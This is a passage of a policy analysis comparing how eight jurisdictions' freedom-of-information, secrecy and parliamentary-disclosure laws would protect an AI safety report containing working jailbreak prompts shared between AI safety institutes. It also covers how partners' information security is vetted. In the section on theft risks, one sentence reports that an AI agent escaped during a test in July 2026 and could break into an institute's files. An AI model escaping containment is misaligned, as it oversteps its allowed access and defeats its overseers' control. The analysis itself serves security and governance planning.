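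Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The 2009 executive order on classification presumes damage to national security from the unauthorized release of information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, so officials could fairly easily justify classifying the report. They can classify it even after a request arrives, if a senior official takes part in the decision. But CAISI's engineers would then need clearances to read it.

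Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a "person". A federal appeals court held in 1977 that a foreign government body can count as a "person". For decades, officials relying on the exemption usually had to show that release would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. Kenya's institute has no competitors, so officials could hardly have shown this for its information.

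The Supreme Court dropped the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information could qualify without such an assurance, so a foreign institute should get one in writing.

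The developer's description would probably qualify under this test. The Swahili prompts are more doubtful because the public institute that wrote them does not sell anything, so a court might not regard them as commercial. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from release, and judges disagree about what counts as harm under exemption 4.

A 1987 executive order gives some procedural protection. Agencies must normally notify the supplier of confidential commercial information before releasing it, and the order expressly counts foreign governments as suppliers. Kenya would have a chance to object but could not veto the release.

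Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Congress has passed such a statute for securities regulators. Section 24(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides that nobody can compel the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose records from a foreign securities authority, on two conditions. The foreign authority must have determined in good faith, and told the SEC, that public disclosure would violate the laws that apply to it. The SEC must also have received the records under a memorandum of understanding or a procedure it has authorized.

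This protects the records from private lawsuits as well as FOIA requests. It does not let the SEC withhold them from Congress or disobey a US court order in a case that the SEC or the federal government has brought.

CAISI has no equivalent. The Trade Secrets Act does not help, because a federal appeals court held in 1987 that it does not qualify under exemption 3. Section 130c of title 10 would suit Kenya's report well, but it does not cover the Secretary of Commerce, who is responsible for CAISI. It lets the Secretary of Defense, and the Secretary of Energy for national security programmes, withhold unclassified information that a foreign government keeps secret and supplied on condition of confidentiality. A foreign institute with a finding about nuclear risks might therefore get better protection by sending it to the Department of Energy.

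CAISI might also be able to use one of NIST's cooperative research agreements, because the secrecy rule in the statute that authorizes them seems to qualify under exemption 3. The statute also provides for foreign partners, since laboratory directors must consider whether the partner's government allows American organizations to join similar agreements. No such agreement between CAISI and a foreign institute is public, and the prompts might still not count as commercial.

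The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) could close part of the gap. It would establish the centre in law and exempt from FOIA any information that a "covered entity" gives it to carry out its duties. The bill defines a covered entity as one with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate certain AI systems. Kenya's institute evaluates AI systems, so it might qualify. But the bill deals with foreign institutes in a separate clause, which suggests that its drafters did not regard them as covered entities. The FRONTIER Act's exemption, by contrast, is for assessments of developers. A sentence modelled on section 24(d) would settle, in either bill, whether information from foreign institutes is exempt. *AI Security and Innovation Act*, PRIA's summary of H.R. 9363, lists the bill as still in committee.

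Even if Congress added that sentence, some foreign institutes might not be able to use it. A foreign securities authority has to declare that its own law forbids disclosure. The EU AI Office could easily make that declaration because of Article 78 of the AI Act, but UK AISI would have to rely on the general law of confidence.

A recent case shows how the US government handles such requests. In August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy Project asked for the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models before release, and it later sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, were exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions 1, 3 and 5. The Information's *Trump Administration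 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration had reached an agreement with the group in September.

The reply is the government's position, not a court ruling, but it suggests that officials will resist requests for AI testing records. That would give Kenya only limited protection. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between US agencies, so it would rarely apply to a foreign government's report. The government also had to list each record it withheld, and the list gives the framework's title and date. A similar list could reveal that Kenya had sent a report on a particular model, even if the report was never released.

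None of FOIA's exemptions authorizes withholding information from Congress. A committee can subpoena the report, and the executive branch can then offer a closed briefing, claim executive privilege, or refuse and prolong the dispute. If the committee obtains the report, the Constitution protects members who disclose it in the course of legislative business. Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971, and the Supreme Court held the next year that nobody could prosecute or question him for doing so.

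A CAISI employee who leaked the developer's secrets would face up to one year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act, or up to ten under the Espionage Act if the report contains national defense information. The prompts in Kenya's report might fall under neither law. If nobody classified them and a court did not regard them as business information, an employee who leaked them might be fired but not prosecuted.

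### European Union

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents applies to it. The regulation covers documents the Commission receives as well as those it writes.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, without weighing these interests against the public interest in disclosure. It does have to weigh commercial interests, and must grant access if the public interest in disclosure overrides them. Kenya would therefore prefer the Commission to refuse access on international relations grounds, but the Commission would still have to explain how release would harm relations with Kenya.

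The European Commission must consult whoever wrote an outside document before deciding whether to release it, unless the answer is already clear. This applies to foreign governments too, but if Kenya, for example, objects to release, the Commission still makes the decision.

However, if the report is classified "confidential" or higher, Article 9 of the regulation allows the Commission to release it only with the consent of the originator, in this case Kenya. The lower classification "restricted" does not have this effect. Europol, the EU's police agency, held a report on American access to Europeans' banking data and had agreed not to share it without American consent. In a dispute that ended in 2014, the US refused to let even the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, inspect it.

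If the Commission refuses a journalist's request for documents, the journalist can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to the Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. The EU courts mostly defer to EU institutions on security and international relations. In *Sison v Council* (2007), the Court of Justice allowed the Council to withhold the documents it had relied on for a terrorism listing, and even the names of the countries that had supplied some of them.

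Judges examine claims of commercial harm more closely. In 2020 the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report over the objections of its owner, PTC Therapeutics. The court rejected the company's argument that such reports were confidential as a class and held that it had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it. A developer would have to make a similar case to keep a model's test results confidential. The Commission could argue that Article 78 creates a general presumption of secrecy for AI material, like the one courts have accepted for some competition and state-aid files, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

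The European Parliament has less power over the Commission than Congress has over CAISI. It can question commissioners and set up committees of inquiry, but it cannot subpoena documents. Under the 2010 framework agreement between the two institutions, the Commission gives Parliament confidential information from a foreign state only if that state consents.

EU law imposes no criminal penalty for leaking the report. The Commission can dismiss an official who leaks it and reduce their pension, and the duty of secrecy continues after they leave. A prosecution would have to rely on national law, probably Belgium's, and the Commission would first have to waive the official's immunity.

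### Canada and Australia

Canada's Access to Information Act gives Kenya's report the strongest protection of the eight. Under section 13, officials must refuse to release information they obtained in confidence from a foreign government, unless that government consents or publishes it. They do not need to show harm or weigh the public interest.

The same law gives much less protection to the results of tests that the Canadian institute runs itself. Section 20 protects companies' confidential information, but officials cannot use it to withhold the results of the government's own product tests unless a client paid for them. No court seems to have decided whether testing an AI model counts as product testing. If it does, Canada might protect test results it receives from Kenya better than the results of its own tests.

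Section 33 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 also exempts information that a foreign government communicated in confidence, without a public-interest test. The exemption depends on whether Kenya shared the information in confidence at the time, so it can continue to apply after the information has lost its sensitivity. In the UK, by contrast, the terms or expectation of secrecy must still exist when the journalist requests the information.

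These two exemptions make sharing under the Australia–Canada memorandum safer than its weak confidentiality clause suggests. The public-records laws that override the clause also protect material given in confidence, and the memorandum is good evidence that material shared under it was given in confidence.

Orders for documents from the Canadian and Australian parliaments are harder to refuse. In 2021 Canada's House of Commons ordered the Public Health Agency to hand over unredacted documents about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. When the agency refused, the House summoned its president to receive a public reprimand. The government asked a court to block the order but dropped the case after an election was called, and it released most of the documents in 2024. Australia's Senate also orders ministers to produce documents, but they often refuse on public-interest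 grounds, and the Senate rarely imposes more than political sanctions.

In Australia, officials who harm international relations by leaking a foreign government's confidences face up to seven years in prison. Canada's position is less clear. Its security of information law sets a maximum of 14 years for some secrets, but in 2006 an Ontario court struck down parts of the general offence of leaking official information. Prosecutors could instead charge an official with breach of trust, which carries up to five years.

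### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

The AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore are not ordinary government departments. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body with its own staff, hosts Japan's institute. South Korea's belongs to ETRI, a state-funded research institute, and Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University.

Japan has separate public-records laws for ministries and for agencies of this kind. Both exempt information whose release would probably damage trust with another country. But under the law for ministries, the minister needs only reasonable grounds to expect the damage, a provision the law for agencies lacks. Kenya's report might therefore be slightly safer in a ministry than at the institute. Either house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, can also demand records, but the cabinet can refuse by declaring that producing them would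 seriously harm the national interest. Ordinary secrecy offences carry light penalties, but heavier ones apply if a ministry designates the report under the 2024 law.

South Korea's Official Information Disclosure Act exempts diplomatic and security information only if release would probably cause serious harm to important national interests. Such harm would be hard to show for a flaw in a payment system, so the institute might rely more on the exemption for companies' trade secrets. The National Assembly can demand documents from public bodies, which can refuse mainly to protect secrets about the military, diplomacy or North Korea. An official who leaks secrets faces up to two years in prison, but the offence may not cover ETRI's researchers, who are not civil servants.

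Singapore has no general public-records law, so the journalist there cannot use one to request the information. Its Official Secrets Act is broad and carries up to two years in prison for an ordinary leak. In 1994 a court fined five people after a newspaper published an economic growth estimate before its official release. The act may not cover a university researcher who receives a report directly from Kenya, because it mostly concerns information from the government or a government contract.

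### The eight compared

| Jurisdiction | Legal status of the body | Strongest exemption for the report | Main route of compelled disclosure | Maximum criminal penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Part of the Cabinet Office, no statute of its own | Breach of confidence; foreign confidences, weighed against the public interest | Order by the Information Commissioner or a tribunal | 2 years |
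| US | Office within NIST, no statute of its own | Classification; otherwise confidential commercial information | FOIA lawsuit or congressional subpoena | 1 year for business secrets, 10 for defense information |
| EU | Part of the Commission, with powers under the AI Act | International relations, not weighed; originator's veto if classified "confidential" or higher | Challenge in the General Court | None in EU law |
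| Canada | Part of the federal industry department | Foreign confidences, mandatory | Order of the House of Commons | 5 years for breach of trust, 14 for some security secrets |
| Australia | Part of the federal industry department | Foreign confidences, not weighed | Senate order | 7 years |
| Japan | Hosted by a public agency | Damage to trust with another country | Court review or demand from the Diet | 5 years if designated under the 2024 law |
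| South Korea | Part of a state-funded research institute | Serious harm to national interests; trade secrets | Demand from the National Assembly | 2 years, perhaps for officials only |
| Singapore | Based at a university | None needed, as there is no general public-records law | Court order | 2 years |

Penalties are probably the least important difference between jurisdictions, although they vary the most on paper. If prosecutors almost never bring a case, a seven-year sentence deters a leaker only slightly more than a two-year one. Having no criminal penalty at all is more serious, because a partner may find it hard to explain to a developer that a researcher who leaks the developer's secrets has committed no crime.

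The exemptions in freedom-of-information laws matter much more because any journalist can test them by filing a request. Kenya can tell the developer that Canadian officials are legally required to refuse such a request, but it can say only that UK officials will probably refuse. In the US, the outcome depends partly on whether a court considers a jailbreak to be commercial information.

Singapore has no public-records law. This makes it appear safest by that measure alone, but it also makes it harder for a sender to find out what the government itself can do with a report it receives.

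### What a written agreement could cure

An agreement is most useful where the law depends on what the two sides expected. In the UK, terms that require secrecy make a foreign government's report confidential under section 27, but they have less effect under section 41. The ICO's *What else do you need to consider?* warns that calling information confidential in a contract is not enough to make it exempt, and describes a 2014 case in which a tribunal rejected the Tate Gallery's argument to the contrary. In the US, an agreement can provide the assurance of privacy, which remains important after *Argus Leader*. In Canada and Australia, it can show that Kenya sent the report in confidence.

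Kenya should also ask the Cabinet Office to promise to contact it as soon as a request for the information arrives, because the ICO regards consulting the supplier as good practice but not compulsory. The Cabinet Office could also promise to claim every available exemption and to appeal if a tribunal orders release. Once notified, Kenya could explain which passages are still dangerous. Officials are likely to argue better for withholding them with a specific reason than with a general claim about trust between governments.

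An agreement can require the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore to use contracts that bind individual researchers to secrecy and give the institute grounds to dismiss or sue researchers who breach them. The sender could also address the report to a ministry, whose staff are covered by the ordinary secrecy laws, and let the ministry lend it to the institute.

A memorandum cannot give CAISI a statutory exemption, remove the public-interest test from section 27, or bind a legislature. A partner can promise at most to offer a legislative committee a closed session or a redacted copy first, and to tell the sender if the committee insists on more.

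The sender can avoid some of these problems by not handing over the report. Public-records laws generally cover only documents that a body holds or controls. If Kenya lets foreign engineers read the report on its own secure system, without downloading it, the journalist may have nothing to request. The engineers' notes and emails about what they read would still count as records.

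## How a partner's protection is checked

In the example above, Kenya's institute sent its report before it learned about the recipients' laws. A more careful sender would first check the recipients' laws, computers and staff.

The AI network seems to have no agreed procedure for checking how a partner protects confidential information, but securities regulators, tax offices, medicines regulators and defence ministries do. A full assessment begins with a questionnaire and copies of the partner's statutes. The assessors then obtain a legal opinion, ask for evidence of practice and inspect the premises. The assessment ends with a decision, which is reviewed later. Most existing procedures skip at least one of these steps.

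### The questionnaire and the statutes

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators, checks a partner's protection almost entirely through documents. Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), regulators help each other investigate insider dealing, market manipulation and similar offences. A regulator that wants to sign must answer nine questions and attach the laws that support its answers. Most of the questions are about whether it can obtain trading and bank records and send them abroad. The last is about how its law protects the information it receives.

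An AI questionnaire could include that last question almost unchanged. According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a good answer describes the penalties staff face for leaks and lists the other authorities in the country that might see the material. It also explains whether anyone could legally force the regulator to hand the material over, and what defences the regulator would have.

Other regulators judge an applicant's answers. One of IOSCO's seven verification teams checks each application, asks follow-up questions and shows the applicant a draft report. A screening group of signatories' representatives then reviews the report and makes a recommendation. Members with a potential conflict of interest must stand aside.

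The teams check only whether the applicant's law gives it the powers it describes. They do not examine whether the applicant uses those powers or whether its computers are secure. IOSCO tells applicants that the teams are not experts in the applicant's law. A team can confirm that a statute requires staff to keep secrets, but it may not know that a later public-records law overrides that statute. An applicant that left out the later law by honest mistake could still pass. Applicants must supply everything in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, so for a Korean or Japanese statute the team depends on the applicant's translation.

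IOSCO has a sensible rule for applicant regulators that rely on another public body for some of their powers. They usually have to get a written commitment from that body, covering its confidentiality rules among other things. Singapore's AI safety institute could get a similar commitment from the university that hosts it.

### The legal opinion

A lawyer from the partner's country is more likely to notice a later public-records law. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does not require an independent opinion and lets applicants explain their own law. Similarly, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require a foreign agency to provide a written statement establishing its authority to protect a company's confidential commercial information before the FDA shares it.

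A statement from the partner's own lawyers about its legal protections is easy to get, but those lawyers work for the government that wants the material. An independent lawyer has less reason to be optimistic, though even a good one may not know how a security agency interprets its powers.

The sender can learn more from either kind of lawyer by asking about a particular document. For example, Kenya could ask what the Cabinet Office would do if a journalist requested the Swahili prompts a month after the developer had fixed the flaw, when the case for secrecy is weaker. If Kenya asks only whether British law protects confidential information, the lawyer will say yes without explaining how the law would apply to those prompts.

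Opinions also go out of date. One written about the UK institute in early 2026 would not cover its move to the Cabinet Office that July.

### Evidence of practice

Tax offices have the best figures on the difference between law and practice. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts, reviews how countries exchange data on foreigners' bank accounts. It found the legal frameworks of 97% of 118 jurisdictions fully or substantially in line with the standard, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). But when it reviewed how 108 jurisdictions applied the standard, it rated only 68 (63%) as "on track". These ratings cover how well countries collect and send the data, not how well they keep it secret. Still, they suggest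 that a check of statutes alone would pass many partners that a fuller check would not.

The Global Forum reviews confidentiality separately, and a jurisdiction must pass before it can receive anything. The OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* contains nine requirements. One covers the general law on confidentiality, six cover information security, and two cover penalties and the response to breaches. The tax office must show that its security is consistent with the ISO/IEC 27000 series, a widely used set of international standards, or with an equivalent.

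The office must vet its staff and contractors, limit each person to the files they need, and keep logs that would reveal unauthorized access. It must also protect foreign data from arrival to destruction, and its staff must remain aware that the data came from abroad. Security experts from other members judge the evidence with help from the Global Forum's secretariat.

A written policy is easy to produce and may commit its author to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which outsiders cannot check. They also warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. An AI institute's security policy could have the same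 faults, so assessors should also ask for records, such as the access log for a particular file or the report on the institute's last security incident.

US medicines law also requires evidence that a partner protects secrets in practice. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to share companies' trade secrets with a foreign government under a written agreement, but only after certifying that the government has "the authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. Only the Secretary of Health or the FDA's commissioner can certify this. Even then, the statute limits sharing mainly to inspections of drug facilities and investigations of dangerous drugs.

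The EU and the FDA began exchanging confidential information in 2003, but the FDA generally had to remove trade secrets from its inspection reports first. In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed a new confidentiality commitment, which let the FDA send full reports. By then the EU had built up a fourteen-year record of handling less sensitive material.

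A new AI institute has no record of protecting confidential information, and it could never build one if senders strictly required it. The sender can start with material that would do little harm if it leaked, such as unpublished methods for testing ordinary AI abilities, and move on to more sensitive reports after a year or two. But a clean record is weak evidence unless the partner keeps logs that would have revealed a leak.

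### Inspection

Inspectors can compare the records with what they see. In one case, a Global Forum team spent three days in Pakistan assessing how the country protected tax data, ProPakistani reported. Two of its four members came from the OECD and the other two from the tax authorities of Singapore and Mauritius. They met tax officials and staff of PRAL, the company that runs the tax authority's computer systems. Including PRAL mattered because its staff handle much of the data.

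Governments that share classified material usually sign an agreement on protecting it, and these agreements often let each side's security officials visit the other to inspect its protections. Under rules that the Council of the EU adopted in 2013, a visit covers the partner's regulations, how it organizes security, the measures actually in place and how it clears staff. The findings help determine how highly classified the shared material can be. In the United States, a committee from several departments sends teams to survey partners' security.

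An inspection can still miss a lot. The hosts know the date and can prepare, and a team visiting for three days is unlikely to find a skilled intruder who has been in the network for months. Inspectors also learn about the host's weaknesses, so the host has good reason to restrict what they see. Defence ministries rarely publish the results, so there are no pass rates to compare, and a third country cannot easily reuse the findings.

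The right to inspect also depends on bargaining power. Kenya would need to visit eight jurisdictions, at its own expense, to check all the recipients of its report. The British and American governments could refuse to let Kenyan officials examine their networks, and Kenya could do little except withhold its report.

### The decision

Three officials decide on IOSCO applications: the chairs of its board, its emerging markets committee and the group that monitors the memorandum. Before rejecting a regulator, they must tell it in writing which powers it lacks and give it a chance to be heard. It can then ask the board to review the decision. A regulator that lacks the required powers can commit to changing its law, join a separate list of committed members and reapply once the law has changed.

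IOSCO expects the checks to take a few months, partly because the screening group meets only three times a year. Changing a law usually takes much longer. When 110 jurisdictions had gone through verification, 67 (about 61%) had been accepted and the other 43 still had legal obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*.

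IOSCO put more pressure on members that had not signed. In 2010 it asked the committed members to apply for full status by January 2013, and it later published a list of members that had not signed. When IOSCO (2013) adopted its next measures, 97 members had signed and 28 had not. From September 2013, non-signatories could not nominate candidates for leadership positions. They lost their seats on policy committees in June 2014 and their votes that September. IOSCO also offered them technical help and political support.

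Some countries added their own incentives. Markets Media reported that India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the memorandum or had a bilateral one with India's regulator.

According to IOSCO (2022), the memorandum had 129 signatories by October 2022, and its members' requests for information rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. IOSCO's 2026 work programme gives the number of signatories as 131. By comparison, the American antitrust act of 1994 produced one agreement in its first 27 years. IOSCO's penalties may have helped, but so did its technical assistance and its decision to make signing a condition of full membership. The memorandum is also not legally binding, and each regulator joins once instead of negotiating with every partner.

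In 2017, IOSCO added a stricter version that requires more investigative powers. It had 27 signatories before Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). Kenya's admission suggests that a demanding legal standard does not have to exclude countries with smaller markets, if they can change their laws. This kind of pressure would be harder to apply in the AI network, because its members gain less from belonging and would lose less by leaving.

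Tax offices have a useful option between full exchange and none. A jurisdiction can be "non-reciprocal", meaning it sends data to its partners but receives none. Some jurisdictions choose this status permanently because they have no income tax and so no use for the data. Others have it only until they pass the confidentiality review.

An AI institute with weak security could send incident reports to its partners and receive only warnings that contain nothing confidential. But a government may not want to keep sending reports if it gets so little back. Tax offices accept a similar arrangement partly because countries that refuse to exchange data risk being blacklisted, and there is no equivalent blacklist for AI.

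Decisions about whether a partner can protect AI safety information should probably have several grades, like those for classified material. An institute might qualify to receive ordinary test results but not working jailbreaks. A yes-or-no decision would force the sender either to exclude the institute or to trust it with everything.

### Later reviews and the Bulgarian breach

IOSCO's signatories must update their questionnaire answers "as appropriate", but the memorandum sets no date for re-examining them. Any signatory can complain that another has become less willing or able to help. The group that monitors the memorandum can then recommend more time, a full review, public notice of the failure, suspension or expulsion. This process works less well when a regulator's security is getting worse than when it stops answering requests, because its partners are less likely to notice.

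The Global Forum reviews each jurisdiction before exchanges begin and again afterwards. It has since started a third round of reviews because, according to the OECD, technology and cyber threats change quickly. If the Forum finds serious problems, it can suspend a jurisdiction's clearance to receive data.

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media received a large amount of data that a hacker had taken from the country's National Revenue Agency. Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Data Exchanges With Bulgaria Remain Halted After Breach* reports that the breach affected information about 4 million living citizens and 1.1 million dead ones. The stolen files included data that other countries had sent.

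The Global Forum suspended exchanges with Bulgaria as soon as it learned of a data breach at the country's National Revenue Agency, and sent a team of security experts, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). Other countries would not have to send Bulgaria data automatically until the experts had completed a satisfactory review and Bulgaria had fixed the faults they found.

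Several governments also decided on their own to limit exchanges with Bulgaria. Belgium stopped all automatic exchanges, and Germany suspended exchanges of income tax and VAT data, Tax Notes reported. According to International Adviser, Switzerland withheld the account data it was due to send that autumn and planned to resume once the Global Forum had validated Bulgaria's repairs.

Bulgaria still had to send some data. Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) reports that in December 2019 the Bulgarian tax agency told companies it would temporarily send country-by-country reports, which break down multinationals' profits and taxes, without receiving any. At least part of the suspension therefore lasted five months or more. The Global Forum later rated Bulgaria "Largely Compliant", according to BTA's *Bulgaria, National Revenue Agency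 Highly Rated by OECD*, but the Forum uses that grade for exchanges on request, not automatic ones.

Bulgaria had been receiving data, so it must already have passed the first review, but that did not prevent the breach. The suspension could not recover the stolen files, but the shared procedure let every partner stop sending data quickly and gave them a common test for when to start again.

The partners learned of the breach because the stolen data reached the media. A foreign intelligence service that stole jailbreaks from an AI institute would keep the theft secret, and the other institutes might go on sending it reports for years. A suspension of AI information sharing would also need an exception for urgent warnings, because a country whose institute has just lost its files to an attacker may need to know about a dangerous model more than before.

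### Who should do the checking

In the simplest system, partners certify themselves, as American companies did under Safe Harbour. The FDA and defence ministries review partners bilaterally. IOSCO and the Global Forum use peer review, in which members examine each other against shared criteria.

The number of reviews grows much faster with bilateral checks than with a shared system. If all ten members of the AI network checked each other bilaterally, they would need 10 × 9 = 90 reviews, while a shared system would need ten. An eleventh member would add twenty bilateral reviews but only one shared review. Some pairs would have nothing confidential to exchange, so 90 is an upper limit.

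| Method | Cost | Speed | Resistance to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Very low | Days or weeks | Poor, since the partner judges itself |
| Bilateral review | High, because each pair repeats the work | Varies with the partner and the priority it gets | Poor, since friendship or a dispute can affect the result |
| Peer review of documents, as in securities | Low for each member | A few months if the law is already good enough | Fairly good, with shared criteria and a right of appeal |
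| Peer review with visits, as in tax | High for each review, but all members can use the result | Three days on site in Pakistan, plus preparation and follow-up | Fairly good, though reviewers may be lenient |

Bilateral reviews can be slow even between close partners. When the FDA and the EU agreed to rely on each other's factory inspections, the FDA had to assess the inspectorate of each EU country. It approved the first eight in autumn 2017 and the last of the 28 in July 2019. The FDA was assessing the quality of inspections rather than secrecy, but a bilateral review of AI institutes would involve similar work.

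Politics can make a bilateral review too lenient or too harsh. A government may not want to tell an ally that its security is poor, especially during trade talks. It may also fail a partner over an unrelated dispute and cite security as the reason. Peer review makes either bias harder to introduce because several countries see the evidence and apply the same criteria.

Peer reviewers have their own reason to be lenient, since their countries will be reviewed too. In tax reviews, they still seem willing to fail each other. The Global Forum rated 21 of the 108 jurisdictions "Non-Compliant" in its reviews of automatic exchange. It gave Viet Nam the same rating for exchange on request, and the weaknesses it found included procedures for keeping partners' information confidential, as RegFollower reported.

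It is much less certain whether reviewers would fail a country they all depend on. The United States has never adopted the standard for automatic exchange, so reviews under that standard have not tested this. In the AI network, members would have to judge the country whose companies make most of the models they want to examine.

Peer review still seems the best basis for ordinary confidential material. It is the only method that would let Kenya benefit from an inspection in Washington or London, and it also helps weaker applicants if the reviewers offer advice. According to the OECD, the Global Forum gives developing countries a trial assessment of their security before the real one, and its secretariat supported 107 jurisdictions in 2025. The AI network would need staff to offer similar help. The UK, as the network's coordinator, should not manage the review of its own institute.

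Senders will probably want a bilateral check on top of the shared one for the most dangerous material. Belgium and Germany kept the freedom to make their own decisions about Bulgaria, and an AI institute should keep the same freedom with its own partners. Both kinds of check take months, so they have to happen before an emergency.

### What an AI assessment must add

The tax criteria would cover much of an AI institute's ordinary security, but not whether it could resist another state's hackers, whether it handles dangerous tests safely, or whether it keeps partners' material away from its own country's AI companies and spies.

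#### Theft by other states

An office can follow the ISO standards and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American research organization, has defined five security levels for protecting AI models, from SL1 to SL5. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are for attacks by states. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no AI company met SL3 in September 2024.

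RAND wrote its security levels for model weights, but an institute that holds working jailbreaks or a description of a developer's defences may attract the same thieves. A reasonable rule would require the recipient to protect a document at least as well as the sender does. Otherwise, if a developer protects a file at SL3 and the institute protects its copy only at SL2, a thief will target the institute.

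Assessors cannot judge from documents how well a partner institute protects confidential information. They could hire specialists to attack the institute's network without warning its security staff, and measure how long the staff take to notice. A successful break-in would be strong evidence that the protection is inadequate, but a failed one would prove less, because a state can spend more time and money on an attack than the specialists can.

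AI institutes also test software that may be dangerous. An agent could escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and break into the institute's files. Assessors should therefore check that the computers used for testing cannot connect to the ones that store partners' reports.

#### Dangerous test methods

A set of questions about making weapons needs protection both in storage and when staff use it. When an institute tests a closed model over the internet, it sends the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer may keep a copy or train a later model on them. Assessors should ask to see the terms under which developers receive and delete the questions.

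An official doing ordinary office work can disclose one developer's confidential report to a rival by pasting it into the rival's chatbot for a summary. Assessors should check not only whether the institute bans this in writing, but also whether it blocks outside AI services on computers that hold partners' material.

Ordinary security auditors may not recognize which questions are dangerous, so the team would need a specialist in biology or cyberattacks, who would also see the material. To avoid this extra exposure, the sender could first supply a harmless set of questions marked as highly sensitive. After a month, the assessors would ask the institute who had opened the set, where the copies were and which models had received the questions. If the institute could not answer, it would not be ready for the real set.

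#### Separation from developers and intelligence services

A government that receives a developer's secrets may have an interest in that developer's competitors. The UK government is investing in British AI firms, and ETRI, which hosts South Korea's AI safety institute, develops AI itself. The assessors need to know who supervises the partner institute's staff, which of them are on loan from companies, and whether anyone who can open foreign reports also works on a domestic model.

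Securities regulators sometimes pass information from abroad to self-regulatory bodies, such as stock exchanges that supervise their own members. IOSCO's memorandum requires the regulator to first ensure that the body will keep the information confidential and will not use it "for competitive advantage". An AI safety institute could give the same assurance about the research centre or ministry that hosts it.

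Keeping an institute separate from intelligence services is harder. Belfield expects AI companies to need help from their countries' security agencies to reach the highest levels of protection. AI institutes would probably need it too, and an institute that kept these agencies out entirely would be easier for foreign spies to steal from. But the same agencies might use a jailbreak or an unpatched flaw for their own operations. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organizations on cyber defence, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

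The institute could let security agencies test its network without giving them access to partners' reports, and an independent official could check the access logs. A foreign assessor could confirm that these rules exist, but not that an intelligence service obeys them. The host country's law might also forbid the institute from revealing a secret demand for the reports. The sender could reduce the risk by describing what a jailbreak can do and keeping the working prompts on its own system.

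## Tests that exclude a partner

A sender's own law or policy rules out some governments before any questionnaire or inspection. The sender may have a list of countries it will not work with. It may require partners to meet legal or political standards, such as respecting the rule of law or having no record of sponsoring terrorism. It may also exclude countries for reasons such as a lack of technical skill or a past failure to protect a secret.

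Most of the written examples are American. Few of them concern AI, and several combine more than one kind of test.

### Named countries

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Section 411, which names one country, would direct the Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST to seek "alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). Members would support standards led by the private sector, encourage international bodies to adopt American standards, collaborate on research and identify good practice for securing models.

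A member country must have "a high level of scientific and technological advancement" and "sufficient" intellectual property protections, safety standards and risk management. It must also develop and coordinate export controls and research security measures. The draft does not define "like-minded" or "sufficient", so US officials would have wide discretion over whom to admit.

The draft makes China ineligible unless the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, determines in an annual report that China now complies with the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. These reports have criticized China's compliance for years, so the bar would probably last indefinitely. If the Trade Representative did make that finding, four senior officials would have to report to Congress on the security risks of admitting China, its human rights record and whether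 they could monitor its promises, but the draft does not require their report to be favourable.

WTO compliance is an odd test for AI cooperation because China's WTO commitments cover matters such as tariffs, subsidies and market access. China could meet them all without changing its intelligence law, and it could fail the test over subsidies even if it kept every secret it received. The draft does not name Russia, Iran or North Korea, so only the general criteria would exclude them.

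Section 411 covers standards and research, not confidential files. Another part of the draft sets up a testing programme and limits access to confidential information to the programme's staff and the company that supplied it. Coalition partners would therefore not receive it, though officials could publish anonymized totals.

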